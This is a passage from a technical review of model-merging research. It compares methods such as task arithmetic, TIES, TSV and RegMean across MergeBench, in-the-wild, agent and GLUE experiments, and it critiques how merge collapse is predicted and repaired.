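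No method was consistently the safest. RegMean had the highest safety score on three bases, dataless Localize-and-Stitch on three, and TIES and the full Localize-and-Stitch on one each. TIES scored higher than task arithmetic on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (94.5 vs. 80.6) but lower on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (71.6 vs. 75.3).

The toy calculation in the previous section predicts that a larger merge coefficient improves safety when one specialist supplies it and reduces safety when the base model already refuses. He and colleagues note that task arithmetic typically needs a larger coefficient than the plain average, so comparing the two methods roughly tests this prediction. With task arithmetic, safety was higher than with the plain average on two of the four pretrained bases and lower on the other two. On the instruction-tuned bases, it was lower on two, higher on one and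 the same on one. The prediction fails at least for the pretrained models.

One reason may be that the toy calculation assumed the skill specialists don't change refusal behavior. On the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, moving from the plain average to task arithmetic raised instruction following from 8.3 to 31.2 and lowered safety from 71.0 to 59.0. The changes that teach a model to follow instructions may counteract those that teach it to refuse. Fisher merging had the second-highest safety score on that base, 76.0, and the lowest instruction-following score, 5.2, so some of its apparent safety may just be a failure to follow instructions of any kind.

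Safety also has a disproportionate effect on MergeBench's rankings. MergeBench defines average retention as the mean of five separate ratios, but its published figures match the merged model's mean score divided by a single number for each base model. Skills with higher scores therefore count for more, and safety scores are usually the highest. On the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, RegMean ranked first because it scored 71.7 on safety, while no other method scored above 48.2. Without safety, it would rank fifth.

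### Merging whatever is available

People who download models to merge often have a less orderly collection than the five specialists in MergeBench, which have clearly separate jobs. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested that case in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The collection for Llama-3.2-3B included all five MergeBench specialists, a home assistant and a model that evaluates business pitches from a television show.

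They merged random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models, 15 subsets of each size, and also all twelve together. They scored the results on 16 benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of science and common sense. They aimed to improve the base model's average score, not to preserve any specialist's skill. The table shows the mean change from the base model in percentage points, averaged over the four bases. Task Singular Vectors (TSV) and Iso-C are the methods based on singular values.

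| Models merged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| TIES | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Model Stock | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| TSV | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.04 | −2.00 | −2.14 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −1.97 | −2.70 | −3.73 | −5.36 |

Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more models scored higher than its base model. The gain was below one point for three of the four bases and reached 1.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A typical fine-tuned model scored 1.11 points below its base, so the merges did better than most of the models they combined.

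Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four base models. The reported result can't be right for the two Qwen models, because the same table shows 75% and 67% of the individual fine-tuned models scoring above the supposed best one. The reference scores must therefore be too low.

The method Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic is plain averaging, because their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. Their study therefore doesn't show that task arithmetic is the only method that works on language models. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose. Adding twelve task vectors at full strength moves a model twelve times as far as averaging them.

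TIES ran with a coefficient of 0.1 and only the largest 10% of each model's changes, so it could hardly do anything except stay near the base model, and it did stay there. The tuning experiments suggest that this setting wasn't an unfair handicap, at least for merges of twelve models. When Hitit and colleagues merged all twelve, TIES got steadily worse as the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9, whatever share of the changes it kept. They didn't run the same search for merges of two or four, where a larger coefficient might have done less harm.

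The trimming level also put TIES at a disadvantage, though of a different kind. TIES was most accurate when it kept either very few changes or nearly all of them. Hitit and colleagues chose 10% because TIES without trimming behaves much like task arithmetic. That choice is sensible for testing trimming, but it doesn't show the best accuracy TIES can reach.

Averaging probably helps because the harm done by different fine-tuning runs cancels out. Suppose that each fine-tuned model brings a benefit a, which is proportional to the size of its changes, and a harm b, which is proportional to their square. If the N task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, their average has a squared length of only 1/N of theirs. Averaging keeps the mean benefit but divides the harm by N:

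$$\text{gain}(N)=a-\frac{b}{N}$$

The results for single models (−1.11) and for merges of twelve (1.02) give a ≈ 1.21 and b ≈ 2.32. The formula then predicts gains of 0.05, 0.63, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.98 for merges of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models. The actual gains were −0.02, 0.50, 0.74, 0.87 and 0.93. Hitit and colleagues did find that the task vectors were nearly orthogonal.

If this is right, the merges improved mainly by removing damage rather than by combining different skills, and merging ever more models of this kind would gain at most about 1.2 points. It would also explain why TIES did badly at larger coefficients. Its trimming and sign election remove the small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel the large ones, so the damage stays in the merged model.

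Iso-C and TSV moved the models much further from the base than the other methods did, and their merged models lost the most capability. Both methods ran with a coefficient of 1, although Iso-C's coefficient was chosen on held-out data in the original paper. Smaller coefficients might have avoided much of the loss.

Hitit and colleagues attribute the poor results to the random mix of models, whose changes may conflict. To test this, they merged three mathematics models and three medical models built on the same Qwen base. The merge of all six did about as well on each subject as a merge of only that subject's three models. They take this as evidence that merging works when models have distinct roles. But the two merges would also score about the same if averaging left both close to the base model. A better test would compare the merge of six with the individual mathematics and medical models.

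None of the 16 benchmarks tests refusals. Every collection contained at least one "abliterated" model, edited to stop it from refusing requests, so a merge could have gained a point on general knowledge while becoming less safe.

### Merging agents

In *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested merging on agents, which use tools over many steps instead of giving a single answer. They trained one specialist to search the web, one to read long documents and one to look things up in a fixed copy of Wikipedia, each on 4,500 example runs. They then compared 26 merging methods with training one model on all the data. They ran this comparison once each with full fine-tuning of a 30B Qwen3 model, LoRA adapters for the same model, and full fine-tuning of a 4B model.

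The overall score first converts each benchmark result to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean result, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. It then averages the results within each of the three jobs and takes the geometric mean of the three averages:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad G=\sqrt[3]{S_{\text{web}}\,S_{\text{doc}}\,S_{\text{wiki}}}$$

A merge that fails at one job gets a low geometric mean even if it does well at the others. Because z depends on the other results, G is better for ranking methods within one setting than for comparing settings. The table therefore also shows raw scores on GAIA, a set of 103 web research questions, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. RegMean++ is a version of RegMean that uses the merged model to compute each layer's inputs, which addresses the mismatch between layers described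 earlier.

| | GAIA, full | HotpotQA, full | G, full | GAIA, LoRA | HotpotQA, LoRA | G, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web specialist | 62.1 | 34.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia specialist | 23.3 | 48.0 | 30.8 | 35.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| Joint training | 64.1 | 38.0 | 71.1 | 57.3 | 44.3 | 67.3 |
| Plain average | 60.2 | 18.6 | 53.0 | 61.2 | 15.2 | 55.6 |
| DARE | 62.1 | 18.7 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
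| TIES | 62.1 | 25.0 | 54.6 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 53.7 |
| TSV | 55.3 | 35.7 | 62.7 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| WUDI-Merging | 60.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| RegMean++ | 61.2 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 44.9 | 70.2 |

The plain average kept nearly all of the web skill but did worse on HotpotQA than any of the three specialists, including the document specialist, which scored 28.3. Dilution alone would have left its score between theirs. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the web and HotpotQA results to how similar the tasks are, since web search and document reading use tools in similar ways, while looking things up in a fixed collection is more distinct. The Wikipedia specialist had learned to give very short answers, and HotpotQA's main score requires an exact match, so some of the loss may come from longer answers rather than worse research.

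TSV and WUDI-Merging were among the best methods for merging fully fine-tuned models but failed completely with LoRA adapters. Yan and colleagues explain that adapters trained from random starting values occupy separate directions, so methods that search for shared directions remove what each specialized model depends on.

The reason may be more direct for WUDI-Merging, which treats a task vector as a record of the inputs a layer saw in training. A LoRA update is the product BA, where A starts random and B starts at zero. All the input directions in the update come from A, so if A moves little during training, most of them are still random and WUDI-Merging protects the wrong directions. Cutting directions is a less convincing explanation for TSV. With three specialists, TSV keeps about a third of a layer's singular directions, which is hundreds, and these adapters used only eight.

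AdaMerging, which tunes its coefficients to make predictions more confident, scored 57.4 overall on the fully fine-tuned 30B model but collapsed on the 4B model. There it scored zero on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 75.8 for the base model. Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable optimization and overfitting. They had tuned the coefficients on training examples because no unlabeled test examples were available. Simple averages also lost more of their GAIA performance on the 4B model than on the 30B model. Only joint training and RegMean++ ranked among the top two in all three settings.

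Merging did have an advantage over joint training on skills outside the three jobs. Joint training lowered both the mathematics score and a programming score in every setting. The combined drop was 3.5 points with full fine-tuning at 30B, 13.7 at 4B and 20.7 with LoRA. Three merging methods raised or roughly preserved both scores in all three settings, but others did not. With LoRA, the plain average lost a combined 9.3 points and RegMean++ lost 9.8.

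### Task arithmetic as a restriction

All methods that tune coefficients use some held-out data. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether this is a good use of that data. With one coefficient for each of T specialists, a search can move a model with billions of weights in only T directions. This restriction is a form of regularization. It makes overfitting less likely but may rule out the best solutions.

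To measure the effect of the restriction, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of a merged model on the same held-out data. With nine image tasks and the smallest CLIP model, searching for one shared coefficient gave an accuracy of 62.4%, and optimizing a coefficient for each task gave 65.1%. Training the weights gave 80.5%, or 67.2% with only one labeled image per class. The original pretrained model, when trained on the held-out data, also beat task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with optimized coefficients, but it did not beat the merged models after the same training.

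Almost all of the improvement came from outside the T directions of the task vectors' subspace. Yang and colleagues split the change made by training into a part within that subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The part within the subspace lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on its own, while the two parts together raised it by 17.7. Most of the change lay outside the subspace, as expected, since nine directions are a tiny fraction of all those available. That the part inside did not improve accuracy on its own is more informative.

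Restricting the search to one or two coefficients helps when data are very scarce. In a test with only two image tasks and 53 classes, training the weights did worse than searching for a coefficient when there were few examples, but better when there were more. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, since a search over one or two coefficients is too limited to fit the data closely, which also limits overfitting.

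Yang and colleagues merged language models specialized in four tasks: banking questions, medical diagnosis, instruction following and judging how useful an answer is. Further training still helped, even though they had only 361 held-out examples in total. They report results for LoRA training because it usually worked better than updating all the weights, probably by overfitting less. In a separate experiment, sampling random models just outside the subspace raised task arithmetic's score by 3.7 points on the smallest CLIP model but made no clear difference on two Qwen3 models.

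This account explains why a simple method can be safe when there is little data to tune on, but not why task arithmetic beats TIES, which is even more restricted because it uses a single coefficient for all the specialists.

### Command A

Few developers have described merging as a main step in building a released model. Cohere did in *Command A* (2025), its technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business use. Separate teams trained specialist models for areas such as code, mathematics, safety and multilingual use. Cohere merged these models after supervised fine-tuning, trained a second round of specialists from the result with reinforcement learning, and merged those too. It then trained the merged model further on human preferences.

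The main benefit was that each team could choose its own data and training methods without waiting for the others. Hitit and colleagues describe the outcome as similar to MergeBench's, in that the merged model kept much of the specialists' performance in their own domains but didn't surpass it.

The released model's scores also reflect the training that came after the merge, so they don't measure the effect of merging alone. Cohere's procedure fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a good merge is a better starting point for further training than the original model. The conditions also favored merging, because Cohere trained all the specialists from a common model and could coordinate their training, which nobody can do with a collection of downloaded models.

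### Why the rankings disagree

The table shows results for methods that appear in more than one of these comparisons. The columns use different measures, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| | MergeBench skills, retention | Twelve public models, change from base | Agents, full fine-tuning, G | Agents, LoRA, G | Four tasks, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.1 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 55.6 | – |
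| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | – | – | – | 80.5 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 0.1 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 63.8 |
| DARE | 83.1 | – | 51.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| TSV | – | −2.4 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 |

The studies disagree partly because their merges had different purposes. MergeBench and the agent study score a merged model on how well it keeps what each specialist learned, so it helps to preserve large changes that only one specialist made. Hitit and colleagues measure the average score on general tests, which fine-tuning had lowered for most of the models, so it helps to let the changes cancel. TIES is designed to prevent that cancellation, which gives it an advantage in the first two studies and a disadvantage in the third.

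Tuning accounts for more of it. In Yang and colleagues' language experiments, TIES trailed task arithmetic by 13 to 20 points on all four base models, even with its coefficient optimized. But task arithmetic could use a different coefficient for each of the four specialists, while TIES used one for all of them. In MergeBench, where both methods used a single coefficient, the average gap was 2.4 points.

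The type of model matters too. With optimized coefficients, TIES beat task arithmetic by more than two points on two of Yang and colleagues' three CLIP models. The inventors of TIES and many later researchers also tested their methods on CLIP models. TSV depends even more on how the specialists were made, since it failed with LoRA adapters.

The claim that methods become interchangeable at large sizes partly holds. At 30B, three of the four methods behind the original claim (the plain average, DARE and TIES) scored within four points of each other for both kinds of fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning at the same size, the newer methods ranged from 67.5 for RegMean++ to 4.8 for Iso-CTS. Unlike the three simpler methods, RegMean++ needs sample inputs from each task.

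## Predicting which merges collapse (2026)

The comparisons so far judged each merge after it was built. In 2026, several papers looked for ways to predict failures before merging. Two of them seem to contradict each other. One found that conflicts between weight changes barely correlate with failure, while the other predicted failures from the weight changes alone.

### Tasks that fail with every method

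Cao, Ran and colleagues published the first of the two, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, in March. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on eight GLUE tasks, one specialist per task, then merged each base's specialists using each of five methods. They define collapse by performance loss relative to the specialists, so a merged model with a 30% loss keeps 70% of the specialists' performance. The average loss was between 13% and 34% for every method except DARE, which lost up to 66%.

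The averages hide a large spread between tasks. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| QNLI (finding answers) | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
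| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Task arithmetic and SLERP stayed within three points of the plain average on every task. WNLI has two possible answers, so a score of 19.7 is far worse than guessing. The merged model must have usually given the wrong answer or replied in a form that the scoring rejected. The test has only 71 questions, so its scores are also noisy. On QQP all five methods scored exactly 63.2, the score a model gets by answering "no" every time, and neither this result nor the WNLI score looks like a skill that has merely weakened.

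Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. Their analysis of variance gave p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for differences between tasks and p = 0.58 for differences between methods. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-way test of methods treats the huge differences between tasks as noise, which can hide a real effect. The method clearly caused DARE's two scores of zero.

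The pattern also appeared in a public collection of LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. Cao and colleagues drew 25 groups of eight adapters and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30%, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist. In one group, the plain average lost 78% on one task and no more than 17% on any other.

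To find out what sets the failing tasks apart, they ran the specialists on the same 40 inputs and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states (the lists of numbers that a layer passes on). They then converted the distances within each group to similarities, from 1 for the closest pair to 0 for the furthest. For comparison, they computed four measures of weight conflict, including the share of positions with opposite signs and the cosine between task vectors.

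Across all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists, hidden-state similarity correlated with the merging loss for every method except DARE, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.006. No measure of weight conflict had a p-value below 0.085. The correlations differ less than these p-values might suggest. With 28 pairs, p = 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 and p = 0.085 to about 0.33. Hidden-state similarity therefore predicted the losses better, but the best measure of weight conflict may still help predict them. The 28 results also aren't independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them.

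For merges of eight tasks, Cao and colleagues gave each task a difficulty score, the reciprocal of its average similarity to the other seven. WNLI scored 4.89 and QQP 2.51, while the other six scored between 1.47 and 1.78. When they replaced the hardest task in one LoRA group with more compatible ones, the worst loss under TIES fell from 71% to between 18% and 19%. This shows the score can identify the task least similar to the others, but removing the task that had collapsed would have improved the worst result anyway.

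Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, used the same LoRA collection and reached a different explanation. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random partners and found that skills survived best when the base model already did well on the task. The retention measure alone could produce this result, since it also counts what the base model could already do. A second experiment avoided this problem by training each adapter to correct the base model's wrong answer to one factual question. Among the 639 adapters that succeeded, corrections survived merging more often when the base model had been close to choosing the right answer.

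In that experiment, the most robust adapters stayed robust whatever they were merged with, so Rahamim and colleagues describe mergeability as mostly a property of the adapter itself. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They computed 28 measures for each of 190 pairs of CLIP specialists and fitted a separate predictor of retention for each of five merging methods. On average, the five most useful measures for one method overlapped by only 64% with those for another. Measures that compare the models' gradients were the most consistent predictors. These results qualify the claim that the method hardly matters, though merging pairs of image classifiers is a much milder test than merging eight language models.

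### The geometric bound

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let D be the largest distance between any two specialists' hidden states, averaged over inputs as a root mean square, and let d be the number of entries in a hidden state. Their introduction presents the following as a lower limit on the squared distance between a merged model and the specialist it matches worst:

$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,D^2$$

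The case of two specialists shows that this can't be right. Their midpoint is D/2 from each, so its squared distance is D²/4, but the formula gives D²/3 in two dimensions and almost D²/2 in thousands of dimensions.

The formula is an upper limit from Jung's theorem, a 1901 result about the smallest ball that encloses a set of points. It guarantees that some point is at least this close to every point in the set, and the paper's proof uses it that way. The lower limit the paper actually proves is D²/4, which follows from the triangle inequality because no point can be less than D/2 from both of two points that are D apart.

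Where the true minimum falls between these limits depends on the arrangement. If N specialists are all exactly D apart, the best point is their average h̄, and its squared distance to each is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2=\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2=\frac{N-1}{2N}\,D^2$$

This gives D²/4 for two specialists, D²/3 for three and 7D²/16 for eight. The formula in the introduction is exact only when d + 1 specialists are equally far apart. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, that would require merging 4,097 models. The theorem's statement also gives D²/4 as the exact minimum, which is true for two specialists but not for three equidistant ones.

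The assumptions are a bigger problem than the constants. The proof requires a merged model's hidden states to be the weighted average of the specialists' hidden states. It derives this from linear mode connectivity, under which every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss. Taken literally, linear mode connectivity rules out the collapse that the proof is meant to explain.

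The bound also uses a stricter standard than users need, because it measures how well one model can match every specialist on every input. A useful merge only has to match the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the code specialist on code. A jointly trained model has the same D²/4 floor and can still do all the tasks well. The theorem therefore doesn't limit which tasks one model can combine, though the correlation with hidden states is evidence about how merges fail in practice.

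### Drift on each specialist's own inputs

A definition that compares models only where it matters comes from Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, in *Resolving Interference (RI)*. They first defined interference as the drift of the merged model's representations away from those of the specialists. A revised version of the paper, *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), measures the drift in the models' predictions:

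$$\xi(\theta_{\text{merged}})=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_i),\,f(x;\theta_{\text{merged}})\big)\Big]$$

Here Pᵢ stands for the inputs of task i, and f gives a model's probabilities for each possible answer or next token. The drift is zero if the merged model gives the same probabilities as each specialist on that specialist's own task.

To show where the drift comes from, Ramesh and colleagues took a CLIP specialist that read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. They left its own changes intact and added the task vectors of seven other image specialists at full strength, which reduced its accuracy to 41.0%. The loss therefore came entirely from the effect of the other seven on inputs they were never trained for.

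Their remedy trains each specialist a little further before the merge, so that it keeps its earlier predictions on its own task and matches the base model's predictions on the other tasks. The training loss encourages roughly the condition that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues called weight disentanglement. After the extra training, adding the other seven vectors left the house-number specialist at 94.9%.

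With five of MergeBench's specialists for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the extra training raised the average score of task arithmetic from 65.1 to 66.9 and that of TIES from 64.7 to 67.6. The specialists averaged 66.5. These merges had lost little before the extra training, since task arithmetic already had a retention of 97%. AdaMerging had lost more on instruction following, where its score rose from 18.1 to 60.1, against the specialist's 60.8. The method requires every specialist and unlabeled inputs from every task, which in the main experiments were the test inputs.

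The same idea can serve as a forecast. *Watch Where You Linearize* estimates how adding task B's vector will change specialist A's outputs on A's inputs, written z_A, from a single derivative taken at A's own weights:

$$z_A(\theta_A+\alpha\tau_B)\approx z_A(\theta_A)+\alpha\,J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B$$

J_A is the matrix of derivatives of A's outputs with respect to the weights. Across 30 ordered pairs of CLIP specialists at α = 0.4, the forecast had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual loss of accuracy, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between the task vectors. The forecast works best for small steps. For a complete task-arithmetic merge of six specialists, forecasts using one derivative missed the accuracy by 11.3 points on average, and using two derivatives along the way reduced the error to 3.1.

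### Interference as variance

These forecasts need example inputs, but Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) use only the weights in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They call a merge destructive if its average score on six general tests falls more than ten points below the base model's, or if its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) exceeds 100.

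They start from what averaging removes. For a single weight, let τₖ be the change made by specialist k and τ̄ the average change over K specialists. The mean squared change before averaging is the total power P, and the square of the average is the signal power S. The difference is the interference I:

$$I=P-S=\frac1K\sum_k\tau_k^2-\bar\tau^2=\frac1K\sum_k(\tau_k-\bar\tau)^2$$

The last step holds because expanding the square gives P − 2τ̄² + τ̄². Interference measured this way is the variance of the changes across specialists, so it is zero if they all make the same change, however large.

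Specialists can disagree because they push a weight in opposite directions or because only one of them moves it. Lee and colleagues separate the two. Let U be the sum of the upward changes and V the sum of the downward changes, ignoring sign. Cancellation is

$$C=\min\Big(\frac2K\min(U,V)^2,\;I\Big)$$

and dispersion is the rest, I − C. For two specialists with equal and opposite changes, all the interference is cancellation. If only one of them moves the weight, it is all dispersion. The toy example from the first section has both kinds:

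| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by A, B, C | 9, −1, 1 | 6, −8, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Interference | 18.67 | 40.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cancellation | 0.67 | 40.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Dispersion | 18.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The variance shows that the fourth weight barely matters, which a count of sign conflicts would miss. The split shows that almost all of the first weight's interference comes from a change in A alone. Cancellation makes up 69% of the interference over all four weights.

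The step from variance to a warning needs a model of noise. Suppose each specialist's change to a weight is a shared useful change plus an independent error with variance v. Averaging K specialists reduces the variance of the error to v/K, and multiplying the average by a coefficient c makes its standard deviation c√(v/K). Lee and colleagues substitute the average measured interference Ī for v, which gives the score

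$$\text{score}=c\,\sqrt{\bar I/K}$$

Their c multiplies the average of the K task vectors, while the merge coefficient λ used so far multiplies the sum, so λ = c/K. By default they set c = 1/K, which puts a merge of two specialists half as far from the base model as the plain average, and a merge of eight one eighth as far. They also usually shrink all the task vectors to the length of the shortest.

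In the toy example, without that shrinking, Ī is 15.17, and the score is 0.75 at the default c = 1/3 and 2.25 at c = 1, in units of 0.001. The threshold is 1.9, so the same three specialists fall below it with the default coefficient and above it with c = 1.

### Testing the score

Lee and colleagues measured nine merges and set the threshold in the wide gap between the destructive and harmless ones. They then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more merges before testing them, and twelve predictions were correct. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct for nine, so using the score added three correct predictions, all of destructive merges.

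The main comparison covers 22 merges from four model families, seven of which were destructive. The score flagged five of the seven and none of the fifteen harmless ones. The table shows some of these merges, with scores in units of 0.001. "Cancellation" is the share of all interference due to cancellation.

| | Score | Cancellation | Base model | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Japanese + medical text | 5.19 | 0.342 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
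| Qwen2.5-7B, Math + Coder | 4.25 | 0.293 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math + Finance | 0.65 | 0.036 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.013 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, math + chat | 0.23 | 0.348 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, eight lightly tuned specialists | 0.003 | 0.720 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3 + its DPO version | 0.002 | 0.003 | 59.3 | 64.5 |

The score missed two failures, Math + Finance and Coder + Coder-Instruct. Each lost about 30 points, more than any merge that the score flagged. Lee and colleagues also tried a score that uses total power P instead of interference I, and it separated destructive from harmless merges in all 22 cases. The lowest-scoring destructive merge scored 21 times as high as the highest-scoring harmless one. Since P can't be smaller than I, the highest-scoring harmless merge must have scored at least 0.228, so both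 missed merges scored at least 4.8. Disagreement therefore accounted for less than 2% of the total power in Math + Finance and less than 0.2% in Coder + Coder-Instruct.

The two specialists in each pair had made almost the same change to the base model, so a conflict between them can't explain why applying half of that change broke it. The full change produces a working specialist, so the failure must come either from applying only half of it or from how Lee and colleagues merge the models. They merge only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and leave the attention layers at their base values. Under either explanation, the size of the change predicts these failures, but the variance doesn't.

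Measures of direction did worse than chance. Lee and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a useless measure. It was 0.98 for their score, 0.25 for the cancellation share and 0.08 for a measure of disagreement that tracks sign conflict almost perfectly. The destructive merges usually had less sign conflict than the harmless ones. The eight lightly tuned specialists show how this can happen, since they had the highest cancellation share of all and changes so small that it made no difference. (Their merge also had a λ of 1/64, which leaves little room for harm or benefit.)

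To test the role of size more directly, Lee and colleagues continued to pretrain two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. After a billion tokens each, it was 0.70 and the merge scored 55.4, against 56.1 for the base model. After another billion at five times the learning rate, the score was 5.19 and the merge had collapsed to 35.8, even though both specialists had become better at predicting text in their own domains. Because the second test involved both more training and a higher learning rate, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

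The evidence from the 22 merges is narrow because four of the five flagged merges contained a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and the fifth was the pair just described. Lee and colleagues screened 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and all scored below half the threshold. No tested merge scored between 0.70 and 4.17, so the exact position of the threshold remains untested. Yu and colleagues had found a similar problem with DARE, which failed on a code model whose changes from Llama 2 were unusually large.

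### The Qwen2.5 math and code merge

Lee and colleagues studied one destructive merge in detail and used it to test a repair called PRISM. It combines Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, both descended from Qwen2.5-7B. PRISM averages the task vectors first and then moves every averaged change toward zero by a fixed amount, setting it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. For a layer with n weights and average interference Ī, the amount is

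$$t=\sqrt{\bar I}\,\sqrt{2\log n}$$

This threshold comes from a standard method for removing noise from signals. In a layer with about 100 million weights, the second factor is about 6, so PRISM keeps a change only if its average is more than about six times the typical disagreement between the specialists. If cancellation makes up less than 10% of the interference, PRISM skips this step and returns the plain merge. Cancellation was below 10% in both of the failures the score had missed, so PRISM couldn't repair them.

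If the toy example is treated as a layer of four weights, t = 3.89 × 1.67 = 6.5. The largest average change is 5, so PRISM deletes every change and returns the base model. In the real merge, the rule would have kept 0.01% of the changes. A safeguard raised this to 0.1%, so the safeguard rather than the measured interference determined how many changes survived. The remaining update had 2.2% of the average's length.

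The results on four tests that require written answers were as follows. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Math specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Code specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| TIES | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 43.0 |
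| PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM avoided the collapse and beat the other merges on every test, but it scored below the unmerged base model on all of them. On MATH-500, the specialist scored 15.4 points above the base model, while PRISM scored 8.0 below it. Applying more of PRISM's update, by raising c from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, lowered the MATH-500 score from 32.6 to 30.2, 27.0 and 12.6. If the surviving 0.1% of changes had carried the specialist's mathematical skill, the score would probably have risen at first.

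Lee and colleagues tested whether PRISM does anything more than shrink the update. As a control, they scaled the whole average down to the length of PRISM's update. The control scored an average of 68.1 on the six general tests, compared with 67.8 for PRISM and 68.0 for the base model, so shrinking the update was enough to prevent the collapse.

The evidence that PRISM does more than recover the base model's performance comes from a second coding evaluation with a different prompt format. PRISM scored 65.9 on HumanEval, compared with 62.8 for the base model, 62.2 for the control and 64.6 for the code specialist. Its lead over the base model is five of 164 problems, whereas in the first evaluation it solved nine fewer than the base. With instruction-tuned versions of the two specialists, it scored 48.8, against 57.3 for the base model and 81.7 for the code specialist. For this merge, PRISM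 mainly returns to the base model, which the user already had, so predicting the collapse is more useful than repairing it with PRISM.

### Relative conflict and absolute size

The two papers' conclusions about weights are compatible because they rest on different measurements. All four of Cao and colleagues' conflict measures are relative (shares, ratios and cosines). Making every task vector ten times as long would leave them unchanged but multiply Lee and colleagues' score by ten. The relative measures that Lee and colleagues tested also failed. Distances between hidden states generally grow as models move further from their base, which may be one reason these distances worked better than the cosine.

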